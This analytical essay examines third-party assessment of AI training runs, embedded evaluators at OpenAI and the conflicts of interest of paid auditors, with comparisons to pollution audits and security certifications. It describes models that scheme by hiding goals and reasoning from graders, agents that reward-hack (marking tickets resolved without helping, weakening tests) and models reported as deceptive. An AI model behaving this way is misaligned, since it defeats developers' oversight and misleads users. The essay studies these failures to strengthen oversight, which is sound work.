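Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant or agent. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend.

According to Apollo, a scheming model can pass every test of the final version only if it can always avoid serious misbehavior where the developer would notice, and if its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to work out what it would do in other situations.

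A model might acquire both advantages gradually. Early in training it might write out a plan to deceive the grader, and sometimes try it even when it was bound to be caught. Later it might be more careful. It might also stop writing the plan down, because developers often penalise long reasoning. An early checkpoint would then reveal what the final model hides. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely. If a model could hide its goals from the start, examining its training wouldn't help either.

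The proposed assessment has three parts:

| Part | What the assessor examines | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Saved versions of the model from different points in training | A tendency that appears and later drops out of sight |
| Data inspection | The examples the model imitated, its RL environments and graders, and records of its attempts | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and why |
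| Process review | A log of what the developer noticed and changed | Whether the developer repaired causes or only removed symptoms |

An assessor can test checkpoints by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run and getting the transcripts back. Or the developer can let her question the checkpoints herself, so that she can follow up on odd answers. Apollo and OpenAI needed to compare early and late checkpoints to tell that o3's honesty had come to depend more on the grader.

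If a checkpoint pretends to be obedient in one of these tests, it matters greatly whether the model also did this on its real training tasks, because training would then have repeatedly rewarded the pretence. Only a data inspection can settle that, and it might also reveal the cause. A developer can easily remove one bad set of examples, but if hundreds of RL environments each slightly reward pleasing the grader, there is no single fault to fix. Apollo Research worries that a developer's staff will be under pressure to conclude that the problem was easy to fix.

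A process review covers how the developer responds to warning signs. If a model's written reasoning contains alarming remarks, the developer might add training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once could be sensible, but doing it many times is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide what it thinks, even if nobody intended that. Assessors could also see from the log which kind of fix the developer tried last, which mattered a lot in the previous section's example.

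But the developer writes the log and has a reason to understate the number of fixes. An assessor would need at least some checkpoints or data to check the log against. Apollo also admits that nobody knows how much of this fixing is too much.

### Secrets that leak in bulk and secrets that fit in a sentence

Developers have good reason to be nervous about opening their training to outside assessors, because post-training involves some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research points out that some of those secrets are much easier to protect than others.

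Training data and transcripts of a model's reasoning are valuable mainly in bulk. Suppose a rival needs a million transcripts of 20 kilobytes each to train a good imitation of the model, and the developer lets assessors work only on its own machines and take away at most 5 megabytes a day. An assessor could take 250 transcripts a day, which is plenty of evidence for a report, but stealing the full million at that rate would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years.

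Other secrets fit in a sentence or two, such as a better training algorithm or the name of a data supplier. Limits on data transfer don't protect these secrets, because the assessor can remember them, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement. Deeper inspections expose more such secrets. For example, to make sense of a model's recorded attempts at its tasks, the assessor has to know how the developer scored them and which ones it threw away.

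Apollo suggests starting with a small slice of data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The assessor could also practise on an old training run, where secrecy matters less, or write instructions for an AI grader. The developer would run the grader on its own data and share only the scores. These are sensible ways to develop the methods, but they would support only a limited verdict on a current model, since an old run is not the one that produced it and a slice leaves out most of the training.

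Coverity avoided the problem almost entirely. Its customers ran the scanner on their own machines and read the reports themselves, and they almost never let the company see their source code. This worked because the rules were much the same everywhere (for example, a program should release any lock it takes) and the customers' programmers could check each report.

Sending a developer a fixed set of checkpoint tests copies this arrangement, and Apollo thinks developers could start doing it right away. But there is no settled list of rules for detecting scheming, so an assessor has to notice something odd, guess at the reason and try a new test, which is slow if the developer runs every test for her. Coverity's customers also wanted to know about flaws for their own use and weren't asking Coverity to assure the public that their code was safe. An outsider who relies on the developer's test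 results has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly and returned all the results.

Apollo responds to worries about secrecy by pointing out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms all handle valuable secrets. These examples are decent evidence that outsiders can keep secrets, but weaker evidence that AI developers will share them. Listed companies need an audit, and chip designers without a factory can't make chips, but an AI developer can train a model without an assessor. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in making them sound practical.

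Apollo's argument about delay is stronger. Testing the final model delays its release, whereas an assessor can examine a training run while it is in progress.

### The promise of employee-like access

By the end of September 2026, Apollo Research was asking for more than access to training runs. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should work inside the developer with the same level of access as an employee. Developers use their models internally long before release, so a dangerous model could do harm before anyone tests the final version. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how its staff respond to an alarm, which no test of the model itself can measure.

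Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what such assessors would check. It uses "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to claim, with confidence, that:

1. training did not encourage subversion;
2. strong tests and simulated attacks found no tendency towards it;
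3. no model attempted it while the developer was using it internally;
4. the developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

An assessor would try to verify or refute each claim and publish the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect the developer's decisions.

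Anthropic pledged to embed outside assessors with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

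OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed |
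| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug them |

On paper, Apollo Research's access at OpenAI is much better than what METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI would give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how it intervened in training, which at least partly covers all three parts of a training-run assessment.

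However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

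The agreements also limit what the assessors can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo's case for embedding rests partly on the risks from such models. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask both assessors to remove confidential information from their reports.

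The assessors can at least describe these limits in public. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so readers can see how much a clean result covers. Many of the scanner licences described earlier do not let customers publish any results.

Apollo soon used its right to complain. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. It's hard to judge from outside who is right.

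The scope matters a lot, because "training did not encourage subversion" is a claim about the whole of training. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of ten stages of training encouraged subversion, and each stage is equally likely to be the culprit. An assessor examines one stage, makes no mistakes and finds nothing. The chance that some other stage is at fault is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.184.

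Her work has lowered the risk only from 20% to about 18%. If she could examine nine of the ten stages, a clean result would lower it to 2.4%. Even with narrow access, she might find a serious fault, so the pilot is still worth having. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but insists that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

### Would developers pay outsiders to find reward hacks?

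Assessors might get better access if they offered developers something in return. An outsider who spots a broken grader a few days early could save the developer a lot of money. Meinke considered this when proposing training-run assessments and was sceptical. Developers already have a strong incentive to find reward hacking that makes their models less useful, and they know their own systems far better than any outsider. Outsiders are most needed to find problems that developers have less reason to look for, such as a hidden goal that doesn't affect sales.

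Jongwon Park agreed with almost all of the proposal, but not this point. Park expects developers to miss a lot of hacks, however hard they search, because the members of a single internal team share the same blind spots. Companies with strong security teams still pay outsiders to attack their systems (penetration tests) and reward anyone who reports a flaw. Park was writing a case for outside audits of RL environments at the time, so neither of them was neutral.

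The market for RL environments supports Meinke's view that developers care about hacks. Barber and Denain quote one researcher who called robustness against hacking "the minimum", and a founder who needed many rounds of changes to achieve it. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

But buyers expect the company that sells an environment to make it robust. Data vendors' prices already include their own quality checks, and Barber and Denain describe no separate trade in independent audits. One founder told them that developers were building substantially more environments in-house. Developers do this partly to avoid vendors' profit margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A developer that won't tell a supplier what it is training on is unlikely to want to tell an auditor, who could reveal it in a single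 sentence.

Buyers still receive a lot of bad environments. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, which Auriel W wrote from experience of reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini models, describes some that teach the model to cheat. In one example, a customer-support agent is rewarded when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", so it learns to click "resolve" whether or not it has helped the customer.

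Other training environments penalise correct behaviour. Suppose a sales agent works with a simulated customer database that sometimes returns information several minutes old. The agent makes a sensible decision from that data, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A detector for reward hacking would miss this because the agent isn't cheating. Auriel W advises buyers to read the records of what the model did, and to fix the environment first if it causes more than 5% of attempts to fail.

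Such complaints partly support both sides. The buyer found the faults, as Meinke would expect, but sometimes only after they had ruined a training run.

Routine quality checks can even let the worst tasks through. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Suppose a model tries an impossible task 128 times and gets a high score three times, each time by cheating. The success rate is 2.3%, so the task looks hard but useful. Training then reinforces the cheating, and nobody would notice without reading those three attempts.

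In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. So a developer will sometimes act on its own bad test results even when that delays a product. But customers would probably have noticed these faults, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do about a fault they wouldn't notice.

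Three months earlier, METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often. OpenAI had either missed many of those hacks or decided to tolerate them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites protection against blind spots as a reason to use outside assessors. METR's new assignment explicitly includes failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, which is very close to what Park had in mind.

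Park is probably right that outsiders would find more hacks. The scanner studies suggest the same, since different tools and testers kept finding different flaws. Whether a developer would pay to have the extra hacks found depends mostly on how much damage each one does.

Suppose a developer buys 5,000 tasks, of which 100 are hackable. Its own staff find 80, and an outside auditor finds half of the remaining 20. If each of those ten hacks would have wasted only the computing time spent on its task, estimated earlier at $2,400, the auditor has saved the developer $24,000. That wouldn't pay for much of an audit. But if one of the hacks would have taught the model a habit that forced the developer to repeat a week of training, the saving could be much larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A training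 run that used 5% of that computing capacity would cost about $18 million a week.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI is the best evidence so far that a developer wants this kind of help. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The purchase would have brought this work in-house, as developers are already doing with environments.

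Goodfire offers a specialised way of reading models' internal activity, so OpenAI's interest doesn't prove that it would pay for an ordinary outside assessment. The other agreements also reveal little about prices. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

Even if developers paid outsiders to find hacks, the public might not learn much. A developer that wants better training can use an auditor's findings without publishing them. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This market for tools can improve models without giving a hospital or an insurer an assessment to rely on.

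### Companies that deploy agents

Most companies that use AI agents have no say in how developers train the agents. These companies want to avoid expensive mistakes, such as a deleted database or a refund the agent had no authority to promise.

These risks are fairly easy to price. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on coding agents. Watcher's monitoring models would add 3–5%, or $30,000 to $50,000. If agents cause $100,000 of damage a year and the monitor prevents half of it, the company roughly breaks even or gains a little. If they cause only $20,000 of damage, the company loses money even if the monitor prevents all of it. The company can work this out from its own records, because someone usually notices damage such as a missing database.

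The customer can also find out, to some extent, whether the monitor works. If an agent deletes a database and the monitor raises no alarm, the customer knows it missed a real failure. Buyers of code scanners often had to wait years for an attacker to find a missed flaw. Suppliers to these customers therefore have a stronger incentive than scanner vendors had to catch visible, expensive failures.

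But a customer's records don't cover failures that the customer doesn't notice. An agent that quietly weakens a test may cause no trouble for months, and the programmers may then blame an ordinary bug. The customer can't tell whether the agent cheats habitually, because it can't inspect the RL environments where the agent might have learned to. Customers could easily assume that a monitor that is good at catching database deletions also protects them against hidden goals.

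It's hard to tell how many companies have bought such protection, because the most prominent figures come from sellers and don't measure this directly. Promptfoo's user numbers include users of the free edition. Only about 6% of the Fortune 500 were running its enterprise platform in mid-2025, and those companies may have wanted it to find ordinary security faults.

CrowdStrike's deals for two testing firms suggest that a large security company expects demand, but they don't show how many customers use such products or act on the alarms. Apollo Research gives away Watcher's standard edition, so even a large number of users wouldn't show what those users would pay.

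Customers could pool their money to pay for an assessment of the training that they can't inspect themselves, but each would prefer to wait for the others to pay and then read the published result. Suppose an assessment costs $5 million and would be worth $20,000 to each of a model's 1,000 business customers. Together they would gain $20 million, four times the cost, but no single customer would pay 250 times what it stands to gain.

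The developer could solve this by paying for the assessment and charging each customer $5,000 more. It would have good reason to if customers would otherwise choose a rival's model. But if customers can't tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, the developer can buy a cheap one that finds nothing and still charge the extra $5,000.

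## Does an assessor report accurately when the assessed company pays?

A developer that wants a clean report doesn't have to bribe anyone. If it pays for the assessment, it can usually influence the result in four ways:

1. It chooses the assessor.
2. It decides which models, data and staff the assessor can see, and for how long.
3. It reads the findings before anyone else does, and may be able to have some of them removed.
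4. It decides whether to hire the assessor again.

An assessor who hopes for another contract can work out which findings the client would like without being told. An owner has even more power over an assessor than a client does, which is why OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is a concern.

*Deliberate leniency* means that the assessor finds a hidden flaw in a model but leaves it out of the report, or describes it so mildly that nobody worries.

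A developer can benefit from *shopping* for an assessor even if every assessor is honest. Suppose one assessor catches a certain flaw 90% of the time and another catches it 40% of the time. A developer whose model has the flaw can raise its chance of a clean report from 10% to 60% by hiring the weaker assessor.

*Selective publication* can mislead readers even when the assessors are good. A developer could hire three assessors, each with an independent 70% chance of finding a flaw, and publish only a clean report. The chance that at least one misses the flaw, and so produces a clean report, is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

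Leniency, shopping for a favorable assessor, and selective publication can all leave the public reading the same clean report, but they need different remedies. Punishing dishonest assessors would reduce leniency but do nothing about shopping or selective publication, because in those cases no assessor has lied.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

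Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke. The rules looked sensible. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

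Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. So auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
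- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

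Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
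| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors apparently invented readings that were legal but not suspiciously low. The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

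Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at factories under the new rules. So the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

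The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

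A Gujarat auditor who took a sample and sent it to a laboratory would get roughly the right answer, so the main problem was getting her to do that and report the result. In an AI assessment, even an honest assessor may lack tools that can find a hidden goal, and no payment scheme will fix that.

### Credit ratings and website seals

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and the borrower (the "issuer") often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects accuracy. Griffin and Tang (2011) looked at one agency's ratings of investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, where issuers paid one and investors paid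 the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit the idea that the prospect of future fees affects judgement.

Websites can buy a similar kind of approval called a trust seal, a badge that a certifying company lets a site display to reassure its visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the seals on about half a million popular sites with automated tests for junk mail, unwanted software and other nuisances.

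Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Untrustworthy sites presumably had more need of the seal. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Its seal covered privacy policies, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman thinks his tests are closer to what users care about, which seems fair, though he was on the advisory board of the company that ran them.

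A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified but examined applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. So taking money from the assessed company doesn't always produce worthless results. But the strictness that made BBBOnLine's certificates more accurate apparently also limited its growth. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed its privacy programme to new ones.

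Security seals are closer to alignment diagnostics because the provider scans the site for flaws. For *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues built an online shop with 12 planted flaws and got seals for it from eight providers. The best provider found five of the 11 flaws it claimed to look for, and two providers found none. Three ordinary web scanners each found five or six of the 11, so most providers could have done better with tools already on sale.

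The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. They discovered a flaw in another certified shop before they had started, when an apostrophe in their request, in a word like "don't", caused a database error.

Nine volunteers are a small and perhaps unusual sample, and the scans may have been poor only because good ones cost more. But the way the seals worked clearly favoured the paying client. Most providers designed their seals to become invisible if a site failed its scan and didn't fix the flaw in time, so a visitor couldn't tell a site that had failed from one that had never bought a seal. The most widely used seal, Norton Secured, stayed visible even when the scan found flaws.

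### Who pays the assessors of AI models?

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and Barnes, who runs it, has stated that it takes no payment from the leading developers for evaluations. Its funding comes mainly from donations, though it refuses any from those developers' employees, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does use a large amount of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally charge for.

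This protects METR from losing fees, but OpenAI still had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, assessed the same model under almost the opposite arrangement to METR's. It sometimes asks companies to cover the costs of an assessment, but it discloses the funding and never makes it depend on the result. The developer sees the report early and can ask for confidential business information to be removed. It has no authority to remove a finding for being unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any deletions affect its conclusions. A customer would therefore trust METR's report more if they considered only who paid, but would trust SecureBio's more if they considered only who could block the report.

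SecureBio bases these practices on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations. The rules limit leniency, and SecureBio's habit of publishing its own reports limits selective publication. Neither can prevent shopping, because a developer that dislikes the rules can hire another assessor. Assessors wrote the standard themselves, and Gujarat's auditors broke much tougher rules when nobody checked.

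Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard", although his staff helped to write it. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million, and no donor had given more than half.

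AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no cash from developers, as TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports. It takes donations from developers' non-executive employees, which METR refuses. Its donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants audits to check compliance with them. AVERI therefore has more reason to exaggerate the need for audits than to approve of a particular model.

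Apollo Research has moved furthest towards a commercial model. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors led by the venture fund 50Y, mainly to build products such as its monitor, Watcher. Philanthropy would still pay for some of its research and its work on governance.

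To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors hold a third of the seats at either size, so unless they have a veto, the other directors can outvote them.

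Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), written two months before the change, sets out the company's financial rules. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price. It refuses payments that depend on an evaluation's outcome, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

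These are good rules, but they don't remove the interest in repeat business, because next year's contract might depend on this year's findings even when the fee is fixed. Watcher also gives Apollo an opposing incentive, since alarming findings about AI agents could help it sell monitors. The credit rating evidence suggests that the product side's influence over the research side is worth watching.

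### The case for commercial assessors

Apollo's main argument for becoming a company is that it expects demand for its evaluations to grow beyond what a non-profit could easily meet. METR's difficulties support this argument, because it has fallen behind on its measurements and has to compete with AI developers for staff. AVERI wants $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, which is about $460,000 per person per year. If good assessors are that expensive, donors may struggle to pay for enough of them.

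Philanthropic gifts can be large, though. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a gift of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This funding avoids dependence on AI developers but creates dependence on one donor, which also supports AVERI.

Concern for its reputation should deter a commercial assessor with many clients from hiding bad findings. Suppose that hiding one would keep a client worth $1 million a year, but with a 10% chance of exposure, after which every client would leave. An assessor with four such clients would face an expected loss of $400,000 a year, so it would still gain by hiding the finding. With 50 such clients, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, which is more than the client is worth.

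Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so no assessor can have 50 of them as clients. Apollo's other customers might give it a reason to report accurately, since a company that buys Watcher could well leave if it learned that Apollo had hidden something about a model.

But this works only if someone is likely to find out. If the chance of exposure is 1% instead of 10%, even the assessor with 50 clients has an expected loss of only $500,000, and hiding the finding is profitable again. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, which paid it millions for consulting as well as auditing. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but that plainly wasn't enough to ensure accurate reports.

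Non-profits also have a reason to be lenient, because they depend on AI developers for access. An assessor that embarrasses a developer might not get access to its next model before release. Buck, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, writes that Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". But an assessor without such access usually has less evidence.

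Apollo publicly complained about its access at OpenAI, which suggests it hasn't become timid so far. An assessor concerned only with its next contract would probably have kept quiet, but one complaint doesn't show how Apollo would report a serious finding about a model.

### Which Gujarat reforms could work without a regulator?

Fixed fees are the easiest to copy, and Apollo and SecureBio already refuse payment that depends on the result. The fee also has to be high enough to cover the work. If assessors published their fees and hours, customers could spot an assessment that was too cheap to be thorough, just as the low price of audits in Gujarat was a sign that auditors weren't taking all their samples.

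AI developers could also set up a central pool. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding.

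If the pool is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the results can stop contributing, so the fund as a whole may face the same pressure as a single assessor. Developers could reduce this pressure by committing money several years in advance, but they would still control access. The Gujarat experiment also doesn't show that a pool works without the other reforms.

Random assignment would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. It is harder to arrange for AI than for factories because there are few qualified assessors, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such learning is expensive. A fund could draw one name from a list of three for a two-year term. Even a list that short would stop the developer from picking the most lenient assessor.

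Back-checks might work better for AI than they did for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved model doesn't change, so a second assessor can run the same tests on the same model. The second assessor would need the same access as the first and ideally shouldn't compete for the same contracts, just as Gujarat's back-checkers couldn't audit the factories they visited.

The 20% rate wouldn't be enough, though. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance that at least one of them would be checked, while an AI assessor who writes one report a year would have only a 20% chance of a check. Repeating a random part of every assessment would be better.

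None of this stops a developer from withholding an unfavorable report. In Gujarat, the auditor sent every report to the regulator as well as to the factory. Without a regulator, the developer and the assessor could announce each assessment at the start and give a publication date for the report, so that people would notice if it never appeared.

An assessor who rates several developers also has to decide how to treat one that refuses access. Buck points out that if the assessor uses her best guess, a developer that is doing worse than she expects gains by hiding it. If she assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss her rating as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies, gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the site less credible.

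Without a legal duty to take part, the developers with the most to hide can also stay out of any scheme strict enough to expose them. And an honest report changes little if nobody acts on it. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten Gujarat factories had their utilities cut off at least once, so factories had good reason to care what an honest auditor would write. A voluntary scheme for AI would need customers, investors or insurers to penalize developers financially for bad reports.

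## Can laws, standards or insurers create demand for accurate results?

A rule can force a company to buy a test, but the company may still prefer a test that finds nothing. The payment card industry has had this problem for years. Visa, MasterCard and other card brands require online shops to pass regular security scans, but researchers have found that shops with serious flaws can pass.

### How a faulty shop got its certificates

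*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the system for checking the security of shops that take cards. The card brands run a council that sets a security standard. Every three months, a shop has to fill in a questionnaire about its security, have an outside vendor scan its website, and send the results to its bank to keep the account that lets it take cards. Shops with fewer than a million card transactions a year don't need an on-site audit. To get on the council's list of approved vendors, a vendor pays a fee and scans a test system under the council's supervision.

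Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a vendor could detect from outside. Under the council's rules, a shop must fix 26 of those 29 before it gets a certificate. They ordered scans from six vendors, fixed only what each vendor insisted on, and scanned again until the shop passed.

| Vendor | On the approved list? | Price per year | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws fixed to get a certificate |
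|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 21 |
| B | Yes | $250 | 16 | 13 |
| C | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 10 |
| D | Yes | $495 | 17 | 10 |
| E | No | $236 | 16 | 9 |
| F | No | $804 | 7 | 3 |

The vendors are anonymous because some of their terms forbid publishing test results, an obstacle that testers of code scanners also faced. A shop that wanted a thorough scan could not have relied on price. D uses C's scanning system, yet C charges six times as much for the same results, and B, which charges $250, demanded more fixes than either.

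All six vendors certified a shop that still sent login details without encryption, which none of them had noticed. All six did notice that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as a reason to fail a shop, but only A and B failed it. The other four listed the open database as a minor point and issued the certificate.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments, using 17 tests that wouldn't disturb a working site. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more.

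They couldn't confirm that each site had passed a scan, but they reasonably assumed that most had, because banks require it. The 86% also sounds worse than it is. A missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere was by far the most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, and it would take an attacker some effort to exploit. Only 14% sent sensitive information without encryption, and 5% had a database open to the internet.

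### Why shops chose lenient vendors

Suppose a shop is choosing between vendors A and D, whose certificates both satisfy the bank, and each fix costs $200. In the first year, A costs $2,190 plus 21 fixes, for a total of $6,390, while D costs $495 plus 10 fixes, for a total of $2,495.

A's extra fixes would cost the shop $3,895 more. Suppose they would prevent an average of $10,000 in losses from stolen cards. If the shop bears 20% of those losses, it saves $2,000 and should choose D, but if it bears half, it saves $5,000 and should choose A. The certificate requirement is the same in both cases, so the demand for an accurate scan comes entirely from the shop's share of the losses.

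Vendors noticed this early. In 2007, Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was on the approved list, told eWEEK that some customers had argued about the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. His company sent them to another vendor that it expected to be more lenient. Grossman had a commercial reason to criticise rivals for leniency, but Rich Mogull, an independent consultant, described the same pressure in *Security Experts*. Mogull also thought the rules were improving security on the whole, because big retailers had started encrypting card data in their shops.

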